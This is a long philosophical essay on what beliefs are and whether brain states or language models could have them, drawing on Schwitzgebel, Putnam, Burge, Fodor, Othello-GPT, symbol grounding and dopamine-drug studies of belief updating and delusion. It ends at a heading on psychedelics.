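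Representationalists will want to know what is in Juliet's belief box. Schwitzgebel thinks that once we have described all her dispositions, there is no further fact to find. I'm not sure that's justified. Gendler argues that beliefs change in response to evidence while aliefs change with habit, and if she is right, the mechanism behind Juliet's bias matters to anyone trying to get rid of it. Schwitzgebel answers that habits respond to evidence too, and that people's considered judgments often don't. It is also unclear that in-between cases favour his account, and Moore and Botterill (2023) dispute this in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*. Schwitzgebel grants that a stored representation could play only part of the role of a belief, so a representationalist can also describe Juliet as in between. An interpretationist might say that crediting her with either belief predicts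 half of what she does, and that neither attribution is simply correct.

Ben, another of Schwitzgebel's characters, reads an email saying that the bridge on his way to work will be closed for a month. The next day he drives to the bridge, remembers the email when he gets there, and does the same thing the day after. He could truthfully say afterwards both that he knew the bridge was closed and that he forgot.

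Representationalism seems to do best here. If Ben's brain stored the information but failed to retrieve it, that explains why one look at the bridge reminds him. Schwitzgebel can list being reminded by the bridge among Ben's dispositions, but the stored record would explain why Ben has that disposition. Schwitzgebel himself concludes that Ben knows the bridge is closed without fully believing it, because knowledge may be more like a capacity and belief more like a tendency. He accepts that this puts him at odds with the many philosophers who hold that nobody can know something without believing it. An interpretationist can best predict Ben's next turn by treating him as thinking the bridge is open, and what he'd tell a passenger who asked about the bridge by treating him as thinking it is closed.

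The Stanford Encyclopedia's article on belief describes Rudolfo, an alien who arrives by spacecraft and becomes a tax lawyer, a football fan and an activist for the Democratic Party. Nobody knows what is inside his head. It seems natural to say that he believes a field goal is worth three points. Interpretationists will agree, and so will Schwitzgebel if Rudolfo has the right experiences as well as the right behaviour. Representationalists can't decide until they know what is inside his head. They may expect to find representations there, because they think nothing could practise tax law without them. The dispositionalist can then ask whether the representations matter in themselves, or only because they sustain the pattern of behaviour and experience.

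Schwitzgebel also describes the reverse case, in which a future brain scanner finds a sentence in Andi's belief box that translates as "giraffes are born six feet tall". Yet Andi would guess three feet if asked, and would be surprised to hear the truth from a zookeeper. Schwitzgebel thinks most people would deny that she has the belief. Many representationalists would too, since a sentence that never affects what she infers or does isn't playing the role of a belief.

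**The lookup table.** In 1981 Ned Block made famous an imaginary machine that converses by looking up replies in a giant table. For every possible conversation up to a certain length, its builders have written down a sensible next reply. If someone asks when the pharmacy closes, it prints "six". If someone tells it about a new notice changing the time to seven, it prints "seven" from then on. Even if a person could make only a thousand different remarks at each turn, there would be 1,000²⁰, or 10⁶⁰, possible sequences of twenty remarks, which is more than the number of atoms in the Earth. Nobody could build the machine, but a theory of belief should still apply to it.

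A representationalist can say that a machine that looks up its replies in a table has no beliefs about pharmacies. Each conversation has its own entry, so nothing in the machine represents a pharmacy's closing time and gets used whenever that time matters. On a purely behavioural view, the machine does have beliefs, at least if conversation is the behaviour that counts. In *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”*, Schwitzgebel notes that on Dennett's and Davidson's views, even a block of balsa wood would have beliefs if it always acted as a believer would. The same reasoning applies to the table. On his own account, the answer depends on whether the machine is conscious. If it isn't, it is at best an in-between case, and he suggests the word "belief*" for what it might have.

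I suspect most people's first reaction is that the table believes nothing and that its builders did all the thinking. If that's right, behavior is not enough for belief, and internal organization matters too, as most functionalists would say. But I wouldn't put much weight on anyone's intuitions here, because the machine would have to be bigger than a planet.

### Could there be no beliefs at all?

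Paul Churchland argued in 1981 that there are no beliefs. He claims that our everyday way of explaining people, which philosophers call folk psychology, is a theory, and that it is radically wrong, as early theories of the heavens were. He expects psychology and neuroscience to eventually replace it with something that has no place for beliefs, just as chemists abandoned phlogiston, a substance they had once invoked to explain burning. On this view, people may still say that Ana believes the pharmacy closes at six, as they say that the sun goes down, but it won't be literally true. The objection that Churchland must at least believe his own theory assumes that accepting a theory means having a belief, which he would deny.

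A better objection is that a theory can be badly wrong about things that exist. Ptolemy was wrong about how the planets move, and nobody concludes that the planets he described weren't there. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, take this objection seriously. They think that we should give up on the things a theory describes only when the replacement contains nothing much like them, and they admit that this is a judgment call. Then they describe a way that memory might work which, in their view, would leave nothing much like a belief. Their argument runs:

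1. Folk psychology treats beliefs as separable. Each has its own content, a person can gain or lose one at a time, and one can be causing something while another lies idle.
2. In certain neural networks, nothing that stores what the network has learned is separable in this way.
3. So if human memory works like those networks, nothing in it is close enough to what folk psychology means by a belief.
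4. So if human memory works like that, there are no beliefs.

To illustrate the first premise, they imagine Inspector Clouseau questioning a butler, who says he spent the night at the village hotel and took the morning train back. Clouseau knows that the hotel is closed for the season and that the morning train no longer runs. Either fact would show that the butler is lying. Folk psychology assumes that there is a fact about which belief Clouseau actually used, even though both lead to the same conclusion.

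For the second premise, they trained a small network on sixteen propositions, such as "Dogs have fur". The network had sixteen input units, four "hidden" units in the middle and one output unit. They coded each proposition as a string of input values. Each hidden and output unit combined its inputs much as a language model's units do, and added a constant, called a bias, to the sum. They trained the network until its output was above 0.9 for every true proposition and below 0.1 for every false one.

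If every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, the network has 68 weights and 5 biases. These 73 numbers jointly store all sixteen answers, and no particular group of them stores "Dogs have fur". The paper therefore argues that it makes no sense to ask whether the network used that proposition on a given occasion, as we can ask about Clouseau. It then describes a second network, trained on the same propositions plus one more. The two networks differed in many places, and no separate part of the second stored the added proposition. Both networks store the information that dogs have fur, yet the paper claims they have nothing relevant in common that a network theorist could describe.

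I find this second comparison less informative than the first. Two networks trained separately can end up with different weights even when they learn the same things. Training the first network a little further and seeing what changed would be a closer match to a person learning one new fact.

Critics have also doubted that such a tiny network shows anything about human memory. People can learn where the car keys are from a single remark, without retraining on everything else they know. Ramsey and colleagues reply that their network did go somewhat beyond its training, since it correctly classified "Cats have legs" as true and "Cats have scales" as false, though neither sentence was in its training data. Their main reply, however, is that they claim only that *if* memory works like this, there are no beliefs. Anyone who is sure that there are beliefs can conclude instead that memory doesn't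 work like this, a conclusion they expect Fodor to welcome.

Another reply is to challenge the second premise. Propositions that share all their weights might still correspond to distinct, separable patterns across many units, even though no single weight belongs to just one proposition, much as two different tunes can use the same piano keys. Whether a given network contains such patterns is an empirical question, which engineers are in effect testing when they try to edit one fact in a language model without disturbing others.

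I find the reply that challenges the first premise most persuasive. If Schwitzgebel or Dennett is right, someone whose brain works like the small network can have plenty of beliefs, because beliefs don't require separable inner parts. In *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, Frances Egan compares beliefs to tables and chairs, which don't stop existing because a science describes the world without them. But if beliefs aren't inner causes, it is hard to say what makes it true that Clouseau relied on his belief about the hotel rather than the one about the train. Asking what he would have concluded without one of these beliefs doesn't help, because he would have reached the same conclusion from the other. Dispositionalists must either find another answer or accept that there was never a fact about which belief he used.

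### Ascribed beliefs and posited states

Some of these disputes may come from using "belief" for two different things. Curry (2021), in *How Beliefs are like Colors*, distinguishes "attitudes of belief", which people ascribe to each other in everyday life, from "cognitive states of belief", which some scientists posit as working parts of the mind.

Curry compares belief to colour. The physical property most closely tied to a surface's colour is how much light it reflects at each wavelength. But surfaces that reflect light differently can look the same colour, and one surface can look different to different observers. Crocuses that look purple to us probably look yellowish to bees. About 60% of people saw the dress in a famous online photograph as white and gold, and about 30% saw it as blue and black. Curry favours the view that colour is a relation between surfaces and those who see them,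 just as wood is nutritious for termites but not for people. Physicists can still measure how a surface reflects light, as long as they don't assume that they are measuring the colour people see.

He thinks ascribed beliefs are similar. Ana has hers because of how she is disposed to act, think and feel, and because she lives among people who interpret such patterns as beliefs. If he is right, it would still be true that Ana believes the pharmacy closes at six even if neuroscientists discovered that her memory works like the small network, and even if eliminativists were right about the states that scientists posit. This would not satisfy Fodor, who thought that everyday explanations work because they pick out real inner states.

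Curry also holds that there would be no believers without anyone to ascribe beliefs. I find that hard to accept about the animals that stalked and hid from each other long before there were people to describe them. But one can keep his distinction without this claim and agree with Schwitzgebel that the patterns exist whether or not anyone notices them.

The distinction means that a chemist who finds a state in Ana's brain may not have found out what she believes. Curry argues that people with different brain states can share a belief, as Putnam argued, and that people with indistinguishable brain states can have different beliefs if their surroundings differ.

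## What makes a belief about one thing rather than another

Content externalism is the view that what makes a belief about one thing rather than another lies partly outside the believer's head. If this is right, the chemist could know the position of every molecule in Ana's head and still not know what she believes. The two best-known arguments for the view describe people who are internally alike but believe different things.

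### Twin Earth

In 1975 Hilary Putnam imagined a planet called Twin Earth, which matches Earth in every detail but one. The liquid in its lakes looks and tastes like water, and people there call it "water", but its molecules aren't H₂O. They have some other makeup, which Putnam abbreviates as XYZ. The year is 1750, so nobody on either planet knows the chemistry. Oscar lives on Earth and has an exact double on Twin Earth. Putnam was writing about what words refer to, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Narrow Mental Content* explains how others extended his argument to beliefs:

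1. Oscar and his double are alike in every internal respect.
2. Oscar's belief that water is wet is about H₂O, and his double's matching belief is about XYZ.
3. Beliefs about different substances differ in content.
4. So what is inside a person doesn't settle the content of that person's beliefs.

The argument depends mostly on the second premise. Putnam thinks people use "water" for whatever has the same underlying nature as the stuff in their own lakes, even before they know what that nature is. If Oscar looked at a glass of XYZ and thought "that's water", he would be wrong, while his double would be right about the same glass. Someone who thinks "water" in 1750 meant any clear liquid that quenches thirst will reject this. The preprint *Externalism without Essentialism* argues that Putnam's verdict also depends on substances having essences, an idea he later distanced himself from.

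The first premise has a problem because human bodies are mostly water, so Oscar's double can't be an exact one. Putnam had other examples that avoid this. He said he couldn't tell an elm from a beech, yet when he said "elm" he meant elms, because other speakers could tell the difference. On a planet where people had swapped the two words, a molecule-for-molecule double of Putnam would say "elm" and mean beeches.

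### Arthritis

Burge (1979) takes this dependence on other people further in *Individualism and the mental*. He describes a patient who has had arthritis for years and knows a good deal about it. The patient tells his doctor he is afraid it has spread to his thigh. The doctor says it can't have spread there, because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints, and the patient gives up the idea.

Burge then imagines that everyone else had used the word differently:

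1. As things are, the patient believes, falsely, that he has arthritis in his thigh.
2. Doctors and dictionaries could have applied "arthritis" to ailments outside the joints as well, while the patient's own physical history stayed the same, including every word he heard before he spoke to the doctor.
3. In that case he would have had no beliefs about arthritis, since no word he knew would have meant arthritis.
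4. So the content of his beliefs depends partly on how other people use words.

Gabriel Segal objects to the first premise because he finds it odd to say that someone has the concept of arthritis without realising that it affects only joints. Perhaps the patient has a concept of his own, which covers his thigh, and has attached the wrong word to it. But this doesn't fit how the patient responds when the doctor corrects him. He concludes that he was wrong about his thigh, whereas if he had merely picked the wrong word, he could keep his belief and ask what the right word was.

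Burge gives similar examples about sofas and contracts. What counts as a pharmacy is a matter of convention too, so his argument seems to apply to Ana's belief about closing time.

Egan's *Must Psychology Be Individualistic* states Burge's conclusion in terms of supervenience. One kind of fact supervenes on another if there can be no difference in the first without a difference in the second. Burge denies that the contents of beliefs supervene on the believer's own physical states. If he is right, even neurochemistry in the broad sense doesn't determine what someone believes. Lewis's interpreter starts from P, the facts about Karl's body and history. In Burge's case, facts like these stay the same while the belief differs, so the interpreter may also need to know about Karl's neighbours. But the neighbours are physical too, so externalists can still agree that a wide enough set of physical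 facts determines what Karl believes.

### Narrow content

Some philosophers accept these arguments and still think that exact doubles share a kind of content. They call it narrow content, because it depends only on what is inside the person. Wide content depends on the person's surroundings as well. (Narrow content has nothing to do with neurochemistry in the narrow sense. If Ana's beliefs have narrow content, it could depend on her whole molecular state.)

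One argument for narrow content starts from behaviour. Suppose Ana has a double in a duplicate town, whose belief is about a different pharmacy. Both women get up at half past five and turn left at the door. Jerry Fodor argued in 1987 that doubles have the same causal powers, so the content that explains their behaviour must be the same. Burge replies that scientists often classify things by what they do in their normal surroundings. An organ that pumps blood is a heart, but a similar organ whose function is to pump waste is not, even if a surgeon could swap them. Fodor later stopped thinking that narrow content mattered to psychology.

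Saul Kripke's example of Pierre provides a better argument, although Kripke didn't use it this way. Pierre grows up in France with a belief he expresses as "Londres est jolie" ("London is pretty"). He later moves to London, learns English without translating from French, and comes to believe that London is not pretty. He never realises that "Londres" and "London" name the same city. His beliefs have contradictory wide contents, yet he has not reasoned badly, and he could not discover the mistake by reflection alone. Wide content seems to leave out how the world is according to Pierre.

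It is harder to say what narrow content is. It might be a description, such as "the clear, colourless liquid that fills the lakes around here", which picks out H₂O for Oscar and XYZ for his double. But words like "liquid" and "lake" may have wide content themselves. Another proposal treats narrow content as a function that takes an environment and returns a wide content:

- *f*(Earth) = water is wet
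- *f*(Twin Earth) = XYZ is wet

By itself this function is neither true nor false, so some philosophers doubt that it deserves the name "content".

In *The Components of Content*, Chalmers offers a version that can be true or false, which he calls epistemic content. It divides the ways the world might turn out to be into those that fit a thought and those that don't. If the liquid in our lakes turned out to be XYZ, we should conclude that water is XYZ, and we could still think that the lakes contain water. So this possibility fits the thought "the lakes contain water" but not "water is H₂O". Oscar and his double divide the possibilities the same way. However, applying the test requires describing each possibility in words that have no wide content, and critics doubt that there are enough such words.

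Juhani Yli-Vakkuri and John Hawthorne doubt that any version will be useful. In their example, two doubles in identical offices each think "I am in room 250", but one of them is wrong because he is in room 251. If the two thoughts have the same content, that content can be true or false only relative to a person, and similar examples show that it must also be relative to a time. They argue that truth would have to be made relative to more and more things, until the result is no longer a sensible notion of content.

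If narrow content exists, the chemist could in principle discover the part of Ana's beliefs that matters for predicting what Ana will do. She could learn that, as things seem to Ana, the shop Ana thinks of as the pharmacy shuts at six, but not which shop that is or whether Ana is right about it. For that she would need a map of the town and perhaps a dictionary. The larger difficulty is that she still has no way to get from molecules to content of either kind.

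### Cats, and foxes in the dark

Suppose that Ana has a brain state, C, that becomes active when she sees a cat and sometimes when she sees a fox in the dark. We would naturally say that C represents a cat, and that it misrepresents the fox. The disjunction problem is to explain why we should say this rather than that C represents "a cat, or a fox in the dark" and is right every time. The problem matters because a state that could never be wrong would hardly seem to mean anything. According to a passage that Egan quotes in *How to Think about Mental Content*, having "something approximating meaning" requires the capacity to misrepresent.

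Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, survey the main attempts to explain content in physical terms. Several begin with information. Smoke carries information about fire because the two go together reliably. For Fred Dretske, a state carries the information that something is so if, given the state and certain background conditions, the probability that it is so is 1. Suppose C becomes active a hundred times, 95 times for cats and five times for foxes. Then:

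- P(cat | C) = 0.95
- P(cat or fox | C) = 1

Ana's state C carries the information that there is a cat or a fox, but not that there is a cat. If content were simply information, C would never be wrong. Dretske therefore says that a state's content is the information it carries at the end of a learning period. If Ana learned about cats in daylight, with no foxes around, C came to mean "cat", and it misrepresents when a fox later sets it off. But a fox in the dark would presumably have set C off during the learning period too, if one had come by. It is not clear why the absence of foxes should settle what C means.

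Fodor's solution, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* calls the asymmetric dependency theory, is that C means "cat" because the link from foxes to C depends on the link from cats to C, but not the reverse. Foxes set off C only because cats do and Ana takes the fox for a cat. If cats stopped setting off C, foxes would stop too, but if Ana learned to tell foxes apart in the dark, cats would still set it off. C can therefore misrepresent a fox. This works well for someone who already has a concept of cats, but less well for a simple detector that responds to any small four-legged outline, because cats and foxes both set it off for the same reason and neither link depends on the other.

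According to teleosemantics, an approach taken by Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander, a state represents what it has the function of tracking, and it has that function because of past selection. Toads have a perceptual state that responds to small, dark, moving objects, and natural selection favoured it because it helped them catch flies. Neander takes the state to represent small, dark, moving objects. One could also say that it represents food, in which case a toad that snaps at a moving speck of dirt has misrepresented the dirt as food.

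Learning can select states as well. If Ana's brain kept C because it helped her feed the cat, C's function is to track cats, and C misfires when it leads her to feed a fox. A similar state in a mouse might track both cats and foxes, since running from either keeps the mouse alive. A perfect copy of Ana, assembled by accident a minute ago, would have the same chemistry as Ana but no history of selection or learning. Teleosemantics therefore has the odd consequence that none of the copy's states would represent anything.

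Structural theories compare a set of states to a map. A dot on a map stands for a town because its distances from other dots match the town's distances from other towns. On this view, C represents cats if it is related to Ana's states for kittens, dogs and foxes roughly as cats are related to those animals. If a fox triggers C, C misrepresents the fox as a cat. But a single pattern of relations can match several sets of things, as one unlabelled map might fit two islands. A structural theory therefore needs to add something else, such as causes, to determine which set the states represent.

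The remaining approach explains meaning by use. Suppose that someone who accepts both P and Q tends to accept P\*Q, and that someone who accepts P\*Q tends to accept both P and Q. Then "\*" seems to mean "and". In the same way, C might mean "cat" because it leads Ana to expect purring and to fetch the cat food. On this account she misrepresents the fox, because she treats it as a cat. But if all her inferences help determine what C means, its meaning changes whenever she learns something new about cats. Oscar and his double also make the same inferences, so use can determine at most the narrow content they share.

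Philosophers disagree about which theory is right and about whether the project is going well. The blog post *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?* recounts a conversation with three philosophers connected with Rutgers University, where Fodor taught, who regarded it as accepted wisdom there that the project had failed and that nobody had solved the disjunction problem. The post's author thought the project had made important progress.

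### Models that learn from text

Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models meet conditions drawn from all of these theories. Their main example is Othello-GPT, a small model that Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. Probes, small classifiers trained on the model's activations, classified each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty with an error rate of 1.7%, so the activations carry information about the board. They also affect the model's predictions. When the researchers altered the activations that seemed to represent a square, the predicted moves changed to suit the altered board.

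For structure, Goldstein and Levinstein cite a study by Patel and Pavlick of GPT-3, which had learned only from text. When shown how to match the names of reddish colours to numerical colour codes, GPT-3 could extend the pattern to blues, so it seems to have learned how colours are related to each other. As for function, training keeps the weights that reduce prediction errors, much as natural selection keeps useful traits. Goldstein and Levinstein don't think it matters that mutations are random and changes to weights are not, since both processes give a clear sense in which something is working as it should.

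They also report opposing evidence that Othello-GPT may choose its moves with thousands of separate rules of thumb, and that some models that do well on navigation tasks have incoherent internal maps. They accept that these conditions come in degrees, and that a robot vacuum cleaner may meet some of them slightly. They treat it as a separate question whether models act as belief and desire require.

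The Othello result shows that a model can represent something its training text never describes. It shows less about how a model could represent a cat, because the moves determine the board completely, whereas a cat is a physical thing outside the text. Suppose a language model has a state that becomes active when people write about cats. That state might be about cats or about the word "cat". A sceptic could use Fodor's test to argue that it is about the word, since cats affect the state only through words, and "cat" would still activate it if people started using the word for foxes. However, cats affect Ana's state C only through patterns of light on her retina, so unless the test is revised, the same reasoning would make her state about those patterns.

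### Symbol grounding

In 1990, Stevan Harnad described the symbol grounding problem, which asks how the symbols in a system could mean something to the system itself, rather than getting their meaning from the people who read them. Someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written only in Chinese would find each symbol defined only by other symbols.

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller apply the problem to language models with a story about an octopus. Two people on separate islands message each other through an underwater cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable and learns the patterns in their messages well enough to imitate either of them. Then one of them invents a catapult and describes it to the other. Bender and Koller think the octopus can't understand this message, because it has never been able to connect any of the words to things on the islands.

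Goldstein and Levinstein have no firm view about what the octopus can represent, but they don't think the argument rules out representation in language models. Cats cause people to write about cats, and that writing shapes the model, so a long causal chain connects cats to its activations. The causal connection needn't be direct. We can predict a storm from a barometer although neither causes the other, because a fall in air pressure causes both. Goldstein and Levinstein also suggest that a capable enough system could form hypotheses about what produced the text it reads, as scientists did about things too small to see, though they admit there is little direct evidence of models doing this. Some newer models also process images, so an argument based on a lack of sensory input doesn't apply to them in the same way.

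Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen give a different reply, drawing on the same facts about language as Putnam and Burge. Putnam could talk about elms without being able to recognise one because he belonged to a community in which others could. If language models belong to our linguistic community, their word "cat" may refer to cats even though they have never seen one. This is a good reply to the claim that the models' words are meaningless. But Burge's patient accepted the doctor's correction because he meant to use "arthritis" as others do, and it is not obvious that a model intends to use words as others do.

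Even if the reply succeeds, it may not show that the model has beliefs. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that someone who knows no French can read French sentences aloud from a phonetic script. Whether the sentences mean anything when she says them is a different question from what she believes. Likewise, a model's sentence "the pharmacy closes at six" might get its meaning from us even if no state inside the model has that content.

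If a model's internal states get their content from the community, engineers face a version of the chemist's problem. In 1750, people on Earth and Twin Earth would have written the same sentences about "water". Two models trained on those sentences in exactly the same way would end up with the same weights. One would represent H₂O and the other XYZ, but engineers couldn't tell which was which by comparing the weights.

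## How brain chemicals change what people believe

The chemist may not know how to work out what people believe from the molecules in their brains, but she could change the molecules and see what happens to their beliefs. Researchers do something like this when they give volunteers drugs that act on dopamine or serotonin. If the drugs change what people believe, these chemicals play some part in belief, but it doesn't follow that the chemist could work out what Ana believes by measuring their levels. Similarly, coffee may change what a novelist writes, but nobody could reconstruct the novel by measuring the caffeine in her blood.

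### Dopamine and prediction errors

Much of this research concerns dopamine, partly because there is an unusually exact theory of what it does. According to the theory, many dopamine neurons signal a reward prediction error, which is roughly the difference between the reward an animal expected and the reward it got. The formula comes from temporal difference learning, a method that Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto introduced in the 1980s for training computer programs:

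error = reward + γ × (value of the next state) − (value of the current state)

"Value" here means an estimate of future reward, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that discounts future rewards. Suppose a monkey is waiting in a state it values at 4 when a light comes on that usually means juice. The state with the light on has a value of 10. If γ is 0.9 and no juice has arrived yet, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 4 = 5. The error is positive because the wait was worth more than the monkey had estimated. With a learning rate of 0.1, the monkey raises its estimate by a tenth of the error, from 4 to 4.5.

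Dudhabhate and Costa (2026), in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, describe the recordings that made the theory famous. In 1997, Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague reported that 55 to 80% of the dopamine neurons they recorded in macaques behaved much as the formula predicts. These neurons fired more when an unexpected reward arrived and less when an expected one didn't, and a fully expected reward didn't change their firing. There is also evidence that the signal causes learning. A rat that already knows one cue predicts food normally learns nothing about a second cue presented alongside it, because it already expects the food. When researchers artificially activated the rats' dopamine neurons, the rats did learn about the second cue.

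The theory has exceptions. Dopamine neurons that connect to different brain regions behave differently, and in one region dopamine rises as an animal approaches a reward it fully expects, which the simple formula doesn't predict. Even if the theory were exactly right, the error would be a single number, which can't identify the belief behind it. An error of 5 could come from a monkey seeing a light or from Ana finding the pharmacy open when she thought it had closed. The error also concerns only reward, and many beliefs have little to do with reward. To find out whether dopamine affects those beliefs, researchers have to ask people what they think.

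### L-DOPA and bad news

*How Dopamine Enhances an Optimism Bias in Humans* (Sharot, Guitart-Masip and colleagues, 2012) tested whether dopamine affects how people take in news about their own future. Twenty-one healthy volunteers received 150 mg of L-DOPA, which the brain converts into dopamine, and a placebo, one week apart. Neither the volunteers nor the experimenters knew which one they were getting each time.

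On each day, the volunteers estimated how likely 40 bad events, such as robbery or Alzheimer's disease, were to happen to them. After each estimate, a screen showed how often the event happens to people in similar circumstances. After the full list, they estimated all 40 again. If Ana estimated 20% for robbery and the screen showed 30%, that was bad news. If her second estimate was 26%, she had updated by 6 points.

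On L-DOPA, 76% of the volunteers updated less after bad news than they did on placebo. After good news, the drug made no significant difference. L-DOPA didn't affect their mood. They remembered the percentages at least as well as on placebo, so they hadn't forgotten the bad news. Another 19 volunteers took citalopram, an antidepressant that acts on serotonin. It had no effect on updating, but the researchers didn't measure drug levels in the blood, so the dose may have been too low.

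Sharot and colleagues suggest that dopamine normally dips when something is worse than expected, and that L-DOPA interferes with these dips. This fits the prediction-error theory, but *L-DOPA and oxytocin influence the neural correlates of performance monitoring* notes that imaging studies have produced conflicting results on whether L-DOPA strengthens or weakens prediction-error signals. Sharot and colleagues' experiment was also small. *A selective effect of dopamine on information-seeking* describes a later experiment in which volunteers saw how a market had moved and then guessed whether their own stocks had gone up or down. L-DOPA had no detectable effect on their expectations, whether the market had risen or fallen.

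Shah, Harris and colleagues (2016), in *A pessimistic view of optimistic belief updating*, argue that the updating task is flawed and that the tendency to update more after good news than bad is a statistical artefact. One of their worries is that the task can count good news as bad. Suppose Ana thinks the average person has a 50% chance of being robbed, but that her own chance is 20% because she is careful. If she learns that the average is 35%, the task counts this as bad news because 35% is higher than her 20%, even though the average is lower than she thought. Shah and colleagues compared people's updates with those required by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising credences. They found no evidence of optimistic updating in five experiments.

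Garrett and Sharot (2017) replied in *Optimistic update bias holds firm* that two earlier studies had asked people about the average as well as about themselves, and that the asymmetry remained after the researchers reclassified the trials. They also argued that Shah and colleagues had created an artefact of their own by using mostly rare events. If an event happens to 20% of people, a guess can be too high by up to 80 points but too low by at most 20. If everyone then moves halfway to the right answer, people who guessed too high, and so got good news, will usually move further, even if nobody is optimistic. When Garrett and Sharot simulated people who updated at random, this artefact appeared with lists of mostly rare events and disappeared when the rates were centred on the middle of the scale.

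Burton, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Optimism where there is none*, ran three experiments with 300 people in total and found a similar asymmetry for neutral events, where there is nothing to be optimistic about. Jason Burton told Medical Xpress (2021) that this doesn't mean people are never optimistic, only that researchers need better ways to test for it. Garrett and Sharot (2023), in *There is no belief update bias for neutral events*, tested another 100 people and found no asymmetry for neutral events. They also reanalysed Burton's data and concluded that it didn't show the asymmetry either, although one of the measures they list does show it in the pooled data.

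This dispute matters more for whether people are optimists than for whether L-DOPA affects how they update their beliefs. The same volunteers did the task on L-DOPA and on placebo, so an artefact of the task should have appeared on both days. It could explain the difference only if L-DOPA also changed something the artefact depends on, such as how far off the first estimates were. If the effect is real, L-DOPA changed how much the volunteers learned from bad news in general, and the information on the screen determined whether that news was about robbery or Alzheimer's disease.

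### Trust and surprise

In *Blocking D2/D3 dopamine receptors in male participants increases volatility of beliefs*, Mikus, Eisenegger and colleagues (2023) studied beliefs about other people. They gave 76 healthy men either a placebo or 800 mg of sulpiride, an antipsychotic that blocks some dopamine receptors. The men then played a trust game. In each round, a man had 10 points and could give any number of them to a partner. The experimenters tripled the gift, and the partner either shared so that both ended up with equal points or kept everything. Each man played 25 rounds with a partner who mostly shared and 25 with one who mostly didn't.

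The men on sulpiride changed their investments more from one round to the next. To explain this, the researchers modelled each man's belief about his partner as a best guess with some uncertainty. The more uncertain he is, the more weight he gives to each surprise. As a simplified example, suppose he starts with the average estimate, a 0.67 chance that his partner will share, and the partner keeps everything. His estimate falls to about 0.60 if he gives the surprise a weight of 0.1, and to about 0.47 if the weight is 0.3.

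Sulpiride seems to have increased this weight, making the men's beliefs less stable. There was no credible evidence that it changed how much they trusted their partners at the start or how much they invested on average. The increase came mainly from men with a gene variant linked to higher dopamine availability, and the overall effect became less certain when the researchers took working memory into account. Sulpiride also made the men's choices more erratic, which the model has to separate from changes in what they believed.

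Surprise and a change of belief often occur together, so it is hard to tell which one involves dopamine. Schwartenbeck, FitzGerald and Dolan (2016), in *Neural signals encoding shifts in beliefs*, designed a task to separate them. In each trial, 27 volunteers in a brain scanner saw a shape and heard a tone, then won or lost a few pence. Each shape and tone was either "good", meaning that it predicted a win, or "bad". At any given time, either the shapes or the tones predicted the outcome correctly 90% of the time, and the others were irrelevant. The volunteers had to keep track of which to use, because this switched every so often.

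Suppose Ana has no idea whether to go by the shapes or the tones, so her credence in each is 0.5. We can measure her surprise at an outcome as −ln P(outcome), and the change in her belief as the sum of P(after) × ln[P(after)/P(before)] over both possibilities.

- If the shape and the tone are both good and she loses, her surprise is −ln 0.1, or about 2.3. But the loss was equally unlikely either way, so her belief doesn't change.
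- If the shape is good, the tone is bad and she loses, her surprise is only −ln 0.5, or about 0.7. But her credence that she should go by the tones rises to 0.9, and the change in belief is 0.9 ln 1.8 + 0.1 ln 0.2, or about 0.37.

Activity in a part of the midbrain rich in dopamine neurons tracked changes in belief, while activity in some frontal regions tracked surprise. The scanner measured blood oxygen, so this is only indirect evidence about dopamine. Even if Schwartenbeck and colleagues are right about the midbrain signal, the chemist could tell from the signal alone how much Ana had changed her mind, but not whether she now believed in the shapes or the tones. If she had won in the second example instead of losing, her credence in the shapes would have risen to 0.9, and the change would again have been 0.37.

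### Delusions

Someone with psychosis may become convinced that the neighbours are spying on him, and a drug that blocks dopamine receptors may help. The psychiatrist Shitij Kapur set out an explanation in 2003, known as the aberrant-salience account. Dopamine helps to mark things as important. If the system misfires, a parked car or a stranger's cough seems to mean something, and the person looks for an explanation. The idea that the neighbours are spying on him would explain the car, the cough and whatever comes next. On this account, the particular belief comes from the person's search for an explanation rather than directly from too much dopamine.

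*Dopamine manipulations modulate paranoid social inferences in healthy people* (Barnby, Bell and colleagues, 2020) summarises the evidence that dopamine is involved in psychosis. Brain imaging has found increased dopamine in the striatum, a region deep in the brain, before and during psychotic episodes. Stimulants such as methamphetamine, which increase dopamine activity, raise the risk of psychosis, and antipsychotics work mainly by blocking dopamine receptors. But scientists still argue about how disturbed dopamine activity leads to delusions.

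The details of delusions also vary with time and place. In 1810, John Haslam, the apothecary at London's Bethlem hospital, described a patient named James Tilly Matthews, who believed that a gang was controlling his mind with an "Air Loom", a machine that ran on gases. Borut Škodlar and colleagues studied records from 1881 to 2000 of patients with schizophrenia in Ljubljana, and found that delusions of outside control involving technology became more common after radio and television spread. Dopamine has not changed since 1810, so the choice of machine must come from something else. The general theme varies less, though. Persecutory delusions are the most common kind, so a disturbance of dopamine might make people more likely to form beliefs about threats without determining who the enemy is.

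Antipsychotics seem to weaken delusions indirectly. Kapur thought they reduce the sense that things are significant, and that the patient then has to work through the belief, which can take weeks. In a small 2006 study, Romina Mizrahi, Kapur and colleagues found that patients became less preoccupied with their delusions, and acted on them less, before they became much less convinced of them. Conviction can fall as well, but if the drugs simply removed the belief, the preoccupation, the behavior and the conviction should disappear together.

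Barnby and colleagues tested dopamine drugs on 27 healthy men, who took L-DOPA, the antipsychotic haloperidol and a placebo on different days. In a game, a partner either split ten pence with them or kept it all, and the men rated how much the partner wanted to harm them and how much he was acting out of self-interest. On haloperidol, they rated harmful intent lower and self-interest higher. L-DOPA didn't make them more suspicious, although the researchers had predicted it would, and it made them less suspicious of fair partners.

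Haloperidol therefore changed which explanation the men favoured, not just how sure they were of a belief they already had. But the experimenters had given them the explanations to choose from, and the choice was about something that had just happened in front of them. Neither drug changed how much the men agreed with statements about politics, religion, science and morality. Barnby and colleagues suggest that a brief change in dopamine may not be enough to affect long-held beliefs.

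### Psychedelics and the nature of reality

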